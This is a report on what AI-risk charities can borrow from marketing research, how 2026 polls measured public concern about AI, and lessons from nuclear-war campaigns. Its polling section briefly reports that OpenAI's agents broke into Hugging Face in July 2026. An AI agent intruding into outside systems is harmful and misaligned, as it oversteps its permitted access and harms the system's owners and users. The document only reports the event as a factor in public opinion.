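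The remedy also has to come from governments. The closest commercial parallel is American advertising for prescription drugs, which urges viewers to ask their doctor, so viewers have to persuade someone else to act. Drug companies also send salespeople to the doctors. Similarly, a charity that pays for adverts asking people to email their legislators should also pay for someone to visit those legislators.

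The most important difference between advertising a product and warning about a catastrophe is that exaggeration does more harm in a warning. Someone who believes an exaggerated claim about a soft drink loses two dollars and learns from trying it. People can't test a warning about a catastrophe that way, so an exaggerated one may go uncorrected for years, frightening people and perhaps leading to a bad law. It can also ruin the campaign if a confident prediction fails. The anti-smoking campaign "truth" managed to be aggressive without inventing anything, partly because it could quote the tobacco companies' own documents. AI companies publish reports on the dangers of their systems, and a campaign could use those in the same way, as long as it also quoted the doubts in them.

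## Why marketing is practised widely and studied comparatively little

Almost every organisation uses marketing, but comparatively few scholars are said to study it. This could mean that there are hardly any marketing researchers, that there are few for the size of the industry, that their work has little influence, or that they seldom study what marketers do. Which of these is true affects how far a charity can trust what it borrows from marketing.

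### How many people do it and how many study it

WARC forecasts that companies will spend about $1.34 trillion on advertising worldwide in 2026, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). That is roughly 1% of the world's economic output. WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, expects advertising's share of the world economy to be the highest since 1999, according to Journal du Net's *Boostées par l'IA, les recettes publicitaires mondiales vont grimper de 8,9%* (2026). AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026) reports that about 40% of the money goes to the American market.

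The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 434,000 advertising, promotions and marketing managers in the United States in 2024 (*Advertising, Promotions, and Marketing Managers*) and 941,700 market research analysts (*Market Research Analysts*). Together they held about 0.8% of the 170 million jobs it counted that year. The true share of jobs that involve marketing is higher, because these figures leave out salespeople, copywriters and everyone who does some marketing alongside other work.

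Far fewer people train to do research on marketing. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* gives the numbers for American universities:

| Field | Research doctorates in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Psychology (all branches) | 3,951 |
| Economics | 1,385 |
| Social psychology | 185 |
| Finance | 185 |
| Accounting | 150 |
| Marketing | 136 |
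| Applied communication, advertising and public relations | 106 |

*Social psychology is also included in the figure for psychology.*

Psychology therefore produces 29 times as many doctorates as marketing, and economics ten times as many. There was one new marketing doctorate for every 10,100 of the marketing jobs counted above, compared with one new doctorate across all subjects for every 2,900 jobs in the economy.

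The comparison with psychology exaggerates how little marketing is studied, because two-thirds of those doctorates were in clinical, counselling and other applied branches, where many people need the degree to practise. Marketing managers typically need only a bachelor's degree and earned a median of $161,030 in 2024, so few have much reason to spend five years on a doctorate. Marketing looks fairly ordinary beside social psychology or finance. Accounting is an even closer match, with roughly one new doctorate for every 10,500 of the country's about 1.6 million accountants and auditors.

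Marketing also has many researchers and a large literature in absolute terms. At the present rate, American universities would produce about 4,000 marketing doctorates in thirty years, the length of a career, and marketing departments also hire psychologists and economists. Wilkie and Moore (2003), in *Scholarly Research in Marketing*, count nearly 6,000 articles in five leading journals by 1980, four times as many as in 1950.

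Marketing's influence on other scholars is weaker. In *The intellectual ecology of mainstream marketing research*, Clark, Key and colleagues (2013) counted citations among 17 leading business journals from 1990 to 2011, treating each citation as an export from the cited field to the citing field.

| Field | Citations by the other three fields | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 14,585 | 48% |
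| Management | 8,303 | 27% |
| Accounting | 4,958 | 16% |
| Marketing | 2,486 | 8% |

Management journals made 2,237 of the 2,486 citations to marketing journals. Finance and accounting journals made the other 249, about 11 a year. Marketing journals cited management journals about two and a half times as often as management journals cited them.

Clark and colleagues admit that a citation is an imperfect sign of influence, since people cite work they disagree with or haven't read. They also did not adjust for the number of articles each field published, and the database largely omitted one of the five marketing journals before 2000. Their figures cover only business schools, so they do not measure how often psychologists or economists cite marketing research. Even so, the gap between marketing and finance is too large for the missing journal to explain.

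### What marketers do all day

Marketing scholars have written little about marketers' daily work. *Constructions of marketing work* (Miles, 2025) gives the example of the marketing plan, the document in which a company decides whom it wants to reach and how. Students learn to write one, and the most popular textbooks follow its structure. Yet few scholars have studied how companies use marketing plans or whether the plans help.

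Even the professional bodies define marketing differently. The American Marketing Association defines it as creating, communicating, delivering and exchanging things of value, including value to society at large. Britain's Chartered Institute of Marketing defines it as identifying, anticipating and satisfying what customers want, at a profit. Taken literally, the British definition would exclude a charity's campaign to get people to phone their senators.

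Miles reviews several attempts to find out what marketing work involves. Sally Dibb and colleagues compared textbooks, academics' accounts, job adverts and practitioners' own descriptions. All four put customers at the centre and included tasks such as planning and customer analysis, but they grouped and prioritised the tasks differently. Gross and Laamanen found that practitioners' knowledge often resembled textbook theory, although they had adapted it heavily to their workplaces. Challagalla and colleagues interviewed executives and consultants and found that companies often followed their own principles, which reflected their strategy and circumstances.

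These studies suggest that textbooks name many of the right tasks but are a poor guide to how people carry them out. A charity's marketing officer might spend the morning persuading a lawyer to approve one sentence, and the afternoon persuading the director not to add a fourth message to a thirty-second video. In a textbook, this would come under "positioning", probably with nothing about getting legal approval. Most of the evidence, though, comes from people describing their own jobs, and they may make the work sound neater than an observer would. Someone who sat in on the meetings for a few months might find a bigger gap between theory and practice.

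The claim of neglect is therefore false if it means that hardly anyone studies marketing. Marketing has few researchers for the size of the industry, but so does accounting, and marketing has little influence on other business fields. The claim is most convincing about marketing as a job. Scholars have studied consumers and adverts at length, but they know much less about which of marketers' daily tasks make a difference.

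### From farm produce to mathematics

Academic marketing began as a branch of economics. Around 1900, most economists concentrated on production and paid little attention to how goods reached buyers. But cities were growing, and better transport and storage let farmers sell to people far away. According to Wilkie and Moore, professors at several American universities responded with courses on distribution, including one at Wisconsin on "methods of marketing farm products".

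Early marketing scholars asked questions that mattered to the public as well as to companies, such as whether there were too many middlemen and whether advertising raised prices. During the Second World War, 55% of the *Journal of Marketing* dealt with marketing's place in society, for example in articles about rationing and price controls.

After the war, marketing scholars turned to helping managers make decisions. Many ideas that students still learn date from the next fifteen years, including market segmentation and the "four Ps" of product, price, place and promotion. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, wanted business schools to become more scientific. From 1953 it paid for five universities to try new programmes, and later for summer seminars that more than 1,500 teachers attended.

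Two reports in 1959 increased the pressure. Robert Gordon and James Howell wrote one for the Ford Foundation, and Frank Pierson wrote the other for the Carnegie Corporation, another charity. According to Wilkie and Moore, all three complained that professors mostly described how business had worked in the past, partly because nobody had trained them to do anything else. That year, the Ford Foundation also sent a group of promising young professors, including Philip Kotler, to study mathematics for a year at Harvard and MIT. Several of them later wrote the textbooks and trained the researchers that made mathematical modelling central to the field.

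Psychology entered marketing with much less planning. Companies wanted to understand the new mass market, so marketing departments taught themselves psychology and sociology or hired people from those fields. The newcomers often knew little about marketing and still wanted to contribute to their original subjects. In 1970 consumer researchers founded their own association, partly to keep some distance from the American Marketing Association (AMA). By 1977, about two-thirds of the dissertations at the AMA's doctoral students' gathering were on consumer behaviour. The modellers also started their own annual conference, in 1979, and withdrew from the AMA's meetings, which they thought had become too large and varied for serious discussion.

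Kotler and Sidney Levy argued in *Broadening the Concept of Marketing* (1969) that museums, churches and police forces also did marketing, whether or not they used the word. These organisations offer something to a public and try to win its support, so they can choose only whether to market well or badly. David Luck, a marketing scholar, replied that the subject would lose its identity if it extended beyond buying and selling. Kotler and Levy largely won the argument, and social marketing grew out of their idea.

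Training for this kind of work did not keep up. In *Needed*, Wilkie (2005) reports a 1990s survey in which two-thirds of marketing doctoral students were interested in marketing's role in society, but fewer than one in ten had taken a course on it. He warns that a field can lose knowledge that nobody teaches, because researchers come to see anything outside their speciality as unimportant and eventually forget it exists.

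### Do companies keep the answers to themselves?

An advertiser who discovers a better method has a reason to hide it from competitors. Companies own much evidence that most scholars never see. Researchers could compare hundreds of experiments by Facebook advertisers and American political campaigns only because someone gave them access to the archives.

Some companies do share their marketing results with researchers. In 1961, 29 firms paid to set up the Marketing Science Institute, which brings companies and scholars together. It later supported a project in which large companies gave researchers confidential information about their strategies and results to study which strategies were profitable. Companies don't always hide embarrassing results, either. An economics journal published eBay's discovery that its search adverts lost money.

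Secrecy probably explains why much of the best evidence is private, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of research on everyday marketing work. Charities and city councils have few trade secrets to protect, so a scholar could ask to watch how they use their marketing plans.

Small effects may explain why marketing research produces so few firm rules better than they explain why marketing is studied comparatively little. A method that helps a shampoo brand slightly may do nothing for a bank, and a small study of either can easily give the wrong answer. The difficulty of measuring small effects may also deter researchers, but it doesn't have to, since political scientists face the same problem and have responded with enormous experiments.

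### What earns a marketing scholar promotion

A young professor's career depends on publishing in a few leading journals. According to Wilkie, those journals accepted about 10% of submissions in 2005, and at most a quarter of new professors at research universities got a permanent post where they started. These are rough figures from informal conversations with senior colleagues. But someone with six years to prove herself would take a serious risk by spending two of them watching a marketing department at work.

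Baumgartner and Pieters (2003), in *The Structural Influence of Marketing Journals*, found that specialised marketing journals gained influence within the field over time, while general business and managerial journals lost it. In 2012 the editors of *Marketing Science*, the modellers' journal, acknowledged that the field produced many more insights and models than anyone used.

Critics have accused marketing scholars of neglecting theory as well as usefulness. In the best-known attack on the field, published in 1981, Ralph Biggadike called them "technological virtuosi" who solved problems for individual brands and had little interest in general theory. Clark and colleagues quote three decades of criticism from other prominent scholars, some of whom worry that theoretical articles are becoming rarer. The critics could all be right if the journals mainly reward sophisticated methods, which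 need not produce either good theory or useful advice.

Boedecker and Morgan note in *Marketing Scholarship* that critics regularly attack academic marketing as arcane and irrelevant to practitioners. Managers seem to read little of it. The marketing scholar Frederick Webster, quoted by Clark and colleagues, observed in 2005 that many more managers subscribed to management journals than to marketing journals. Gross and Laamanen's study shows that some ideas still reach managers through textbooks, so a marketing officer who has never read the *Journal of Marketing* probably knows the four Ps.

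The lack of readers is partly a result of the other problems, since managers have little reason to read articles that don't help them. It may also make those problems worse, because a scholar who doesn't expect managers to read the answer gives up little by choosing a question that will please reviewers.

### A subject spread across several departments

Much of the best research on marketing comes from people who would not call themselves marketing scholars. Three economists tested eBay's search adverts. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, questioned whether people know what persuades them, and political scientists ran the largest experiments on canvassing. A count of marketing doctorates leaves out nearly all of these people, as well as the 106 doctorates that American universities awarded in 2024 in applied communication, advertising and public relations.

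The study of persuasion is therefore much larger than the study of marketing, but its division among departments still leaves gaps. A consumer psychologist may test a slogan on students without asking whether anyone would see it in real life, and an economist may measure how an advert affects sales but not look into why. Someone running a campaign needs to know both, as well as how to brief an agency and what to do when the budget falls by half, but no single department has much reason to put all that together.

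### Distrust of marketers

Scholars and critics have long distrusted advertising. In his popular book *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), Vance Packard accused advertisers of using psychology to manipulate people, and a year later the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates the desires that advertisers claim to satisfy. Some people also simply look down on marketing. Miles reports that people in British companies commonly call the marketing team "the colouring-in department".

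It is unclear how much low regard for marketing has held back research on it. Accountants may rarely cite marketing journals because they look down on them, or because studies of consumers are seldom relevant to accounting. Distrust can also encourage research, since people often study what they fear, such as political propaganda. A researcher could test the effect of low regard by sending reviewers the same paper, attributed to either a marketing or a psychology department, and comparing their ratings.

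Wilkie raises a more serious objection from inside the field. He argues that scholars who study marketing only from the manager's point of view adopt a company's aims without asking whose interests they serve. He points out that consumers have limited money, so they have to ignore or resist most of the marketing they see. No individual company treats this as its problem. A charity trying to interest people in the risk from engineered pathogens competes with all those companies, and research written from a single company's point of view is of limited help to it.

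The division between departments probably explains much of the apparent shortage of research. Career incentives are the most convincing explanation for why researchers neglect everyday marketing work, and secrecy explains why many good experiments remain unpublished. There is little evidence that distrust contributes to the shortage.

### Does consumer research hold up?

Marketing scholars have rarely repeated one another's studies. In a 1994 paper, Raymond Hubbard and Scott Armstrong examined 1,120 papers published in three leading journals between 1974 and 1989 and found no straightforward replications. Twenty papers repeated an earlier study with some change. Of these, 12 contradicted the original and only three fully confirmed it. This is a poor record for a field that gives advice, although the changes may have caused some of the contradictions and journals may have preferred surprising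 results.

One of the most famous findings in consumer research, that too much choice puts people off, has not held up consistently. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers in a California grocery store could taste jams from a display of either 6 or 24. Of those who stopped at the small display, 30% later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Ten years later, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Results varied widely, and a later review argued that extra choice does put people off in certain conditions, such as when they don't know what they want.

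This matters to a charity deciding whether its website should offer visitors one way to help or six. The jam study seems to support offering one, but the later evidence is inconclusive. The charity would do better to show each version to a random half of its visitors and count how many act.

Other fields have had similar trouble. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies, with only 36% of the replications giving a statistically significant result. For social psychology, which consumer research resembles most, the figure was about a quarter. A similar project the following year confirmed 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics. Neither project drew on marketing journals, so these rates are only a rough guide to marketing research.

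Consumer research has also had a serious case of misconduct. Brian Wansink, a marketing professor at Cornell University, became famous for studies of how plates, packages and portions affect eating. In 2018 Cornell found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. Governments and companies had used his findings for years before other researchers checked them closely, though one man's misconduct is weak evidence about his colleagues.

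The research on advertising and sales is in better shape, but most of it is about products people can buy.

### What a neglected cause can use

For a charity working on existential risk, the useful parts of marketing differ greatly in how easy they are to obtain and how well anyone has tested them:

| What the charity wants to know | Who has the knowledge | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| How to compare two adverts fairly | Anyone, from published work | Very well |
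| How much advertising raises sales of familiar products | Anyone, from published work | Well, mostly for groceries and online shops |
| Whether a particular psychological trick works | Anyone, from published work | Often by one or two small studies |
| Which adverts have worked for similar organisations | Companies, agencies and advertising platforms | Sometimes well, but mostly in private |
| How to brief an agency or write a memorable line | Experienced practitioners | Hardly at all |

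Untested craft knowledge can still be valuable. An experienced media buyer knows which advertising slots are cheap in January, and could save a charity more money than any psychological theory. She has also seen many campaigns from start to finish, which few academics have. But the charity should test her predictions about which message will persuade more people, since practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting this.

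The charity can also question an agency before hiring it. If the agency says an earlier campaign doubled the number of people who signed a petition, the charity should ask what happened in the control group. It should also ask to see the campaigns that failed. An agency that can provide neither may still make good adverts, but its figures are not evidence that it does.

People who work on existential risk have borrowed from both psychology and marketing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 review of how people misjudge global risks relied mainly on psychological research into biases. Trippenbach and colleagues took the methods for their MaxDiff test and audience segments from commercial research. But they had no public record of which messages had led people to act on a risk to everyone, because companies have had little reason to build one.

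Charities could start building that record themselves by pooling their tests. Suppose 20 charities each test a message about AI safety rules on two groups of 500 people. By the rule of 4 ÷ d² for yes-or-no questions, each charity can reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more. If they all test the same message in the same way and combine the results, they have 10,000 people in each group and can detect a difference of 2 points.

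Publishing the results would also help opponents, who could learn which arguments to answer first. Competition for donors may be a greater difficulty, since charities might not want to report that an expensive video achieved nothing. They could register each test in a shared archive before it starts, so that they could not hide a failure. Donors would have to accept that some of the tests they paid for would find no effect.

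## Opinion polls and the effect of events

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity and that its development was moving too fast. The polls give only weak evidence that several alarming events then recently in the news had changed people's minds, because pollsters rarely repeat the same question, and some of the most striking answers are much like those from 2023.

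### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This included 17% who thought it was almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate.

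Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

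| Sponsor | When | Answers about the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Associated Press and NORC | Published 8 October | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The 48% who favoured a pause in Politico's poll and the 30% who wanted to stop in Quinnipiac's may be largely the same people. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, whereas Quinnipiac offered four options, and nearly half of its respondents chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. A campaign for a complete halt should therefore expect support from about three in ten Americans when a milder option is available.

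In a Quinnipiac poll that made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. A campaigner who talks only about losing control of AI leaves out the danger that worries more people.

Opinion is similar in other rich countries. Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes an extension of Politico's poll to Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety.

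In Russia, a poll of 1,800 people in early November asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that over 60% said yes, although its figures (18% "definitely" and 41% "rather") add up to 59%. The popular science outlet Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field sponsored the poll.

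Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, dismissed the Politico results as a typical technology panic. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and predicted that they would lose their fear as they gained experience with it. The evidence for his prediction is mixed. In a 2026 survey by Chapman University, 46% of people who used AI weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. But MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of Americans overall.

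### How wording changes the answer

Three polls from 2023 show how much depends on the question:

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April | How concerned are you about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May | Will AI threaten humanity or help it? | 54% threaten, 31% help |
| August | Could AI eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race? | 76% yes |

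*Questions slightly shortened.*

The April figure comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, and the May figure from a Quinnipiac poll, as reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The August poll, described in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, covered 1,001 registered voters. Opinion may have shifted a little over those four months, but a 30-point shift is hard to believe. Almost anything "could eventually" be a threat, so a person can agree with the August question without being worried.

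Quinnipiac's question in September 2026 was also mild, asking about whether future AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The 73% who were concerned should be compared with the 76% from August 2023 rather than the 46% from April. Comparing 73% with 46% would falsely suggest a surge in concern, but the August 2023 and September 2026 questions still differ too much to show that concern has fallen.

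The alternatives on offer matter just as much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Compulsory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

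Support for a ban was either 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative offered. Support for banning a local data centre similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards rather than one without rules.

The institute is an advocacy group and wrote the answer options. The safety standards it described would explicitly prevent AI from creating bioweapons, while its "no regulation" option left all responsibility with users, which few people would find attractive. But sponsorship alone doesn't explain the high support, since Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

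When the institute also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show it was controllable. Taken literally, that is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them.

The risk looks smaller when people put a number on it or compare it with other problems. Someone who calls the risk "moderate" may mean a chance of only 5%, which was the median American estimate for extinction this century in the survey by Coleman and colleagues. Extinction also ranks low when people compare it with everyday problems, and AI ranks low when they list problems unprompted.

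Even a ranking can mislead. In April 2026, the Chapman survey ranked AI's effect on politics third among Americans' fears, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and its effect on the economy seventh. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but this was also the first year the researchers had asked specifically about AI, so the fear might have ranked just as high the year before.

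### Trends since 2023

The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from asking the same question again, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that bear directly on extinction. The share of Americans who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose again between March 2025 and a later poll that year. This rise came before any AI agent had broken into Hugging Face or any AI company head had called for a slowdown.

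In 2026, YouGov asked a broader question about whether "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% of respondents were concerned. Logically, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone, since AI is a technology. But people don't answer surveys that way, and a vague threat may worry them less than a named one.

Other concerns were growing before the summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern in that group.

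Some measures changed little. In August 2023, 62% of voters were concerned about the growth of AI and 21% were excited. When the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in June 2026, the figures were 56% and 18%. Caution was also common long before the autumn. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach in December 2025. An event can do little to raise support that is already so high, because few people are left to persuade.

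Polls differ on which generation worries most about AI. In the institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. But the Associated Press and NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in the four months between the polls. The institute interviewed only likely voters, and young people who intend to vote in a midterm election aren't typical of their age group. The polls also asked different questions, and a young person can be excited about AI and still think it is developing too fast.

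### What moved opinion in 2026?

Three events may have raised concern about extinction. First, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made catastrophe seem more plausible to people in dial tests. Then, in early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, so he gave up money by leaving, which gave people a reason to take him seriously.

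On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed that development should slow down. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax.

Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei's essay appeared. About half of its American respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. This suggests that many people found the warnings credible, but it can't show how many changed their minds.

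Quinnipiac's polls give the most useful comparison of opinion before and after the three events. In late September 2026, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought it would do more good. The university describes this as little changed since March, before any of the events. The question was only about daily life, so people could still have become more worried about extinction. But the results are no evidence that the public turned against AI in general in September.

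Suppose that a better-timed pair of polls had found concern about extinction rising by 8 points between June and October. The rise would be the sum of several things:

change = existing trend + break-in + resignation + essay + political reaction + sampling error.

The pollster knows only the total change, so different explanations can fit the polls equally well. The break-in might have added all 8 points, or the existing trend might have added 3, the resignation 4 and the essay 3, while Trump's response took away 2.

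More frequent polling would help to separate the effects of events in July from those in September, but the effects of the resignation and the essay would still be hard to separate because the two came within days of each other. If Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) is right that warnings from Anthropic's current and former employees prompted Amodei to write the essay, then the resignation helped to cause it, and part of the essay's effect is also an effect of the resignation.

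Sampling error makes the effect of an event harder to measure. The AI Policy Institute gives its survey a margin of error of 4.2 points. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is 4.2 × √2, or about 6 points, so a real rise of 5 points could easily go undetected. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 people in February–March and again in June–July, but both rounds were too early to measure the effect of events in September.

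Asking people whether they have heard of Coxon would not solve the problem, because people who follow AI news were probably more worried before he resigned. Researchers could instead find people who had missed all three stories and randomly assign each person to be told about one story or none. They would need about 6,400 people across the four groups to detect differences of 5 points. The experiment would still measure only the effect of reading a summary, not of seeing the story on every news programme for a week and hearing colleagues argue about it.

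### Is the issue dividing by party?

In August 2023, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to think that AI could threaten the human race. By 2026 they were less worried on most measures, but the gap varies greatly:

| View | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | August 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
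| AI should be strictly regulated | August 2026 | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 70%* | 60%* | 10 |
| Development should pause | September 2026 | 58%* | 44%* | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| No AI data centre in my community | Autumn 2026 | 85% | 55% | 30 |

*An asterisk marks people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, rather than Democrats and Republicans.*

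Supporters of both parties still largely agree about safety requirements. They disagree more about slowing down, which Trump opposes because he thinks it would give China an advantage. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found a similar split over foreign policy, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate with other countries on AI and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone.

In Blaze Media's breakdown of the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The two groups differed mostly in the share who called the risk "significant", at 17% for Trump voters and 26% for Harris voters. The most alarmed people are apparently not concentrated in either party, which is useful to a campaign that wants a committed minority in both.

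Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) provides the clearest warning of a partisan divide. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Confidence among Americans as a whole had barely moved from 46%, so the total alone would not have shown either change.

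A likely reason is that AI had become associated with Donald Trump, a Republican president who promotes it. Trump has rejected a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. If voters follow their party's leaders, as John Zaller argues, the gap between the parties' voters may widen.

Americans are far from completely divided by party over AI. Slightly more Trump voters favoured pausing development (44%) than continuing it (40%) in a Public First poll, although it was conducted when Trump had barely begun to attack the warnings about AI. The Associated Press and NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. In Europe and Canada, according to Digi24, views of AI mostly cut across party lines. A call to halt development already sounds partisan in the United States, but campaigners there may still have time to keep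 safety rules from becoming a Democratic cause.

### From concern to votes

Shortly before the November midterm elections, nearly three-quarters of voters polled by Quinnipiac said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Voters answering such a question have to imagine two candidates who differ only on AI, whereas candidates on a real ballot also differ on taxes, abortion and Donald Trump.

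The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters for the 2026 midterms. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and many were worried about the cost of living and government corruption, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten wanted to use their vote for Congress to oppose Trump.

AI played some part in the election, mainly through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centres a central part of his campaign, and Gina Hinojosa did the same in the race for governor of Texas.

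These results are weaker evidence of mobilisation than they seem. Voters can call any number of issues a "major factor", and someone who names data centres may still vote for the party they have supported for decades. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

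People also dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as noise and electricity use. CBS did find that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to data centres. But a candidate who stops a data centre in Ohio will satisfy many of his voters without preventing a company from training a dangerous model in Texas.

Search data measure something between concern and action. The jump in searches about AI regulation after the coverage of Adam Raine's suicide suggests that some people became curious enough to look for more information. But a search takes only seconds, and the data don't distinguish a student researching an essay from someone who will later campaign. To learn whether curiosity leads to action, researchers would have to compare the timing of searches with that of letters to representatives, donations and new memberships.

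The oddest sign of the gap is the 17% who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. That would be more than 40 million American adults. If they all meant it, and expected it soon, AI would surely have been the main issue of the election. Some may have been thinking of the distant future, and others probably chose the most alarming answer to show that they disliked AI. Some may believe they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned *The Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

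Politicians may respond to concern even when voters do not act on it, as Kennedy did over Vietnam. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster adoption of new standards for overseeing AI and told state agencies to study whether the most advanced models should be required to have an off switch. Digi24 links such decisions to voters' falling trust in the technology. Newsom is also likely to run for president in 2028, so he has reason to care what voters might do after the next accident, whatever their priorities are in 2026.

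## Earlier public campaigns on nuclear war and climate change

Nobody yet knows how public concern about AI will affect policy. Campaigns about nuclear war and climate change offer some guidance, because they are old enough that historians know which laws and treaties followed them. But so much else happened in the same years that it is hard to tell how much the campaigns contributed.

### A film that most of the country heard about

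On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) puts the audience at 100 million, out of about 234 million Americans. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million.

Few viewers came to *The Day After* unprepared. The National Education Association advised parents not to let children watch it alone. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that antinuclear groups advertised a free telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR, and offered callers a kit with tips on writing to Congress.

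Crossen and colleagues ran national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the broadcast. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or weapons, and no new protest movement followed. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing dozens of studies of the film, some done minutes after it ended and others months later.

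| Outcome | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Belief | People became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival |
| Concern | Some people worried more, for at least a couple of weeks |
| Salience | Viewers and non-viewers alike thought more about nuclear war, but this faded after several weeks |
| Policy support | No measurable change |
| Mobilisation | More people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information; no flood of letters or calls reached the White House or Congress |

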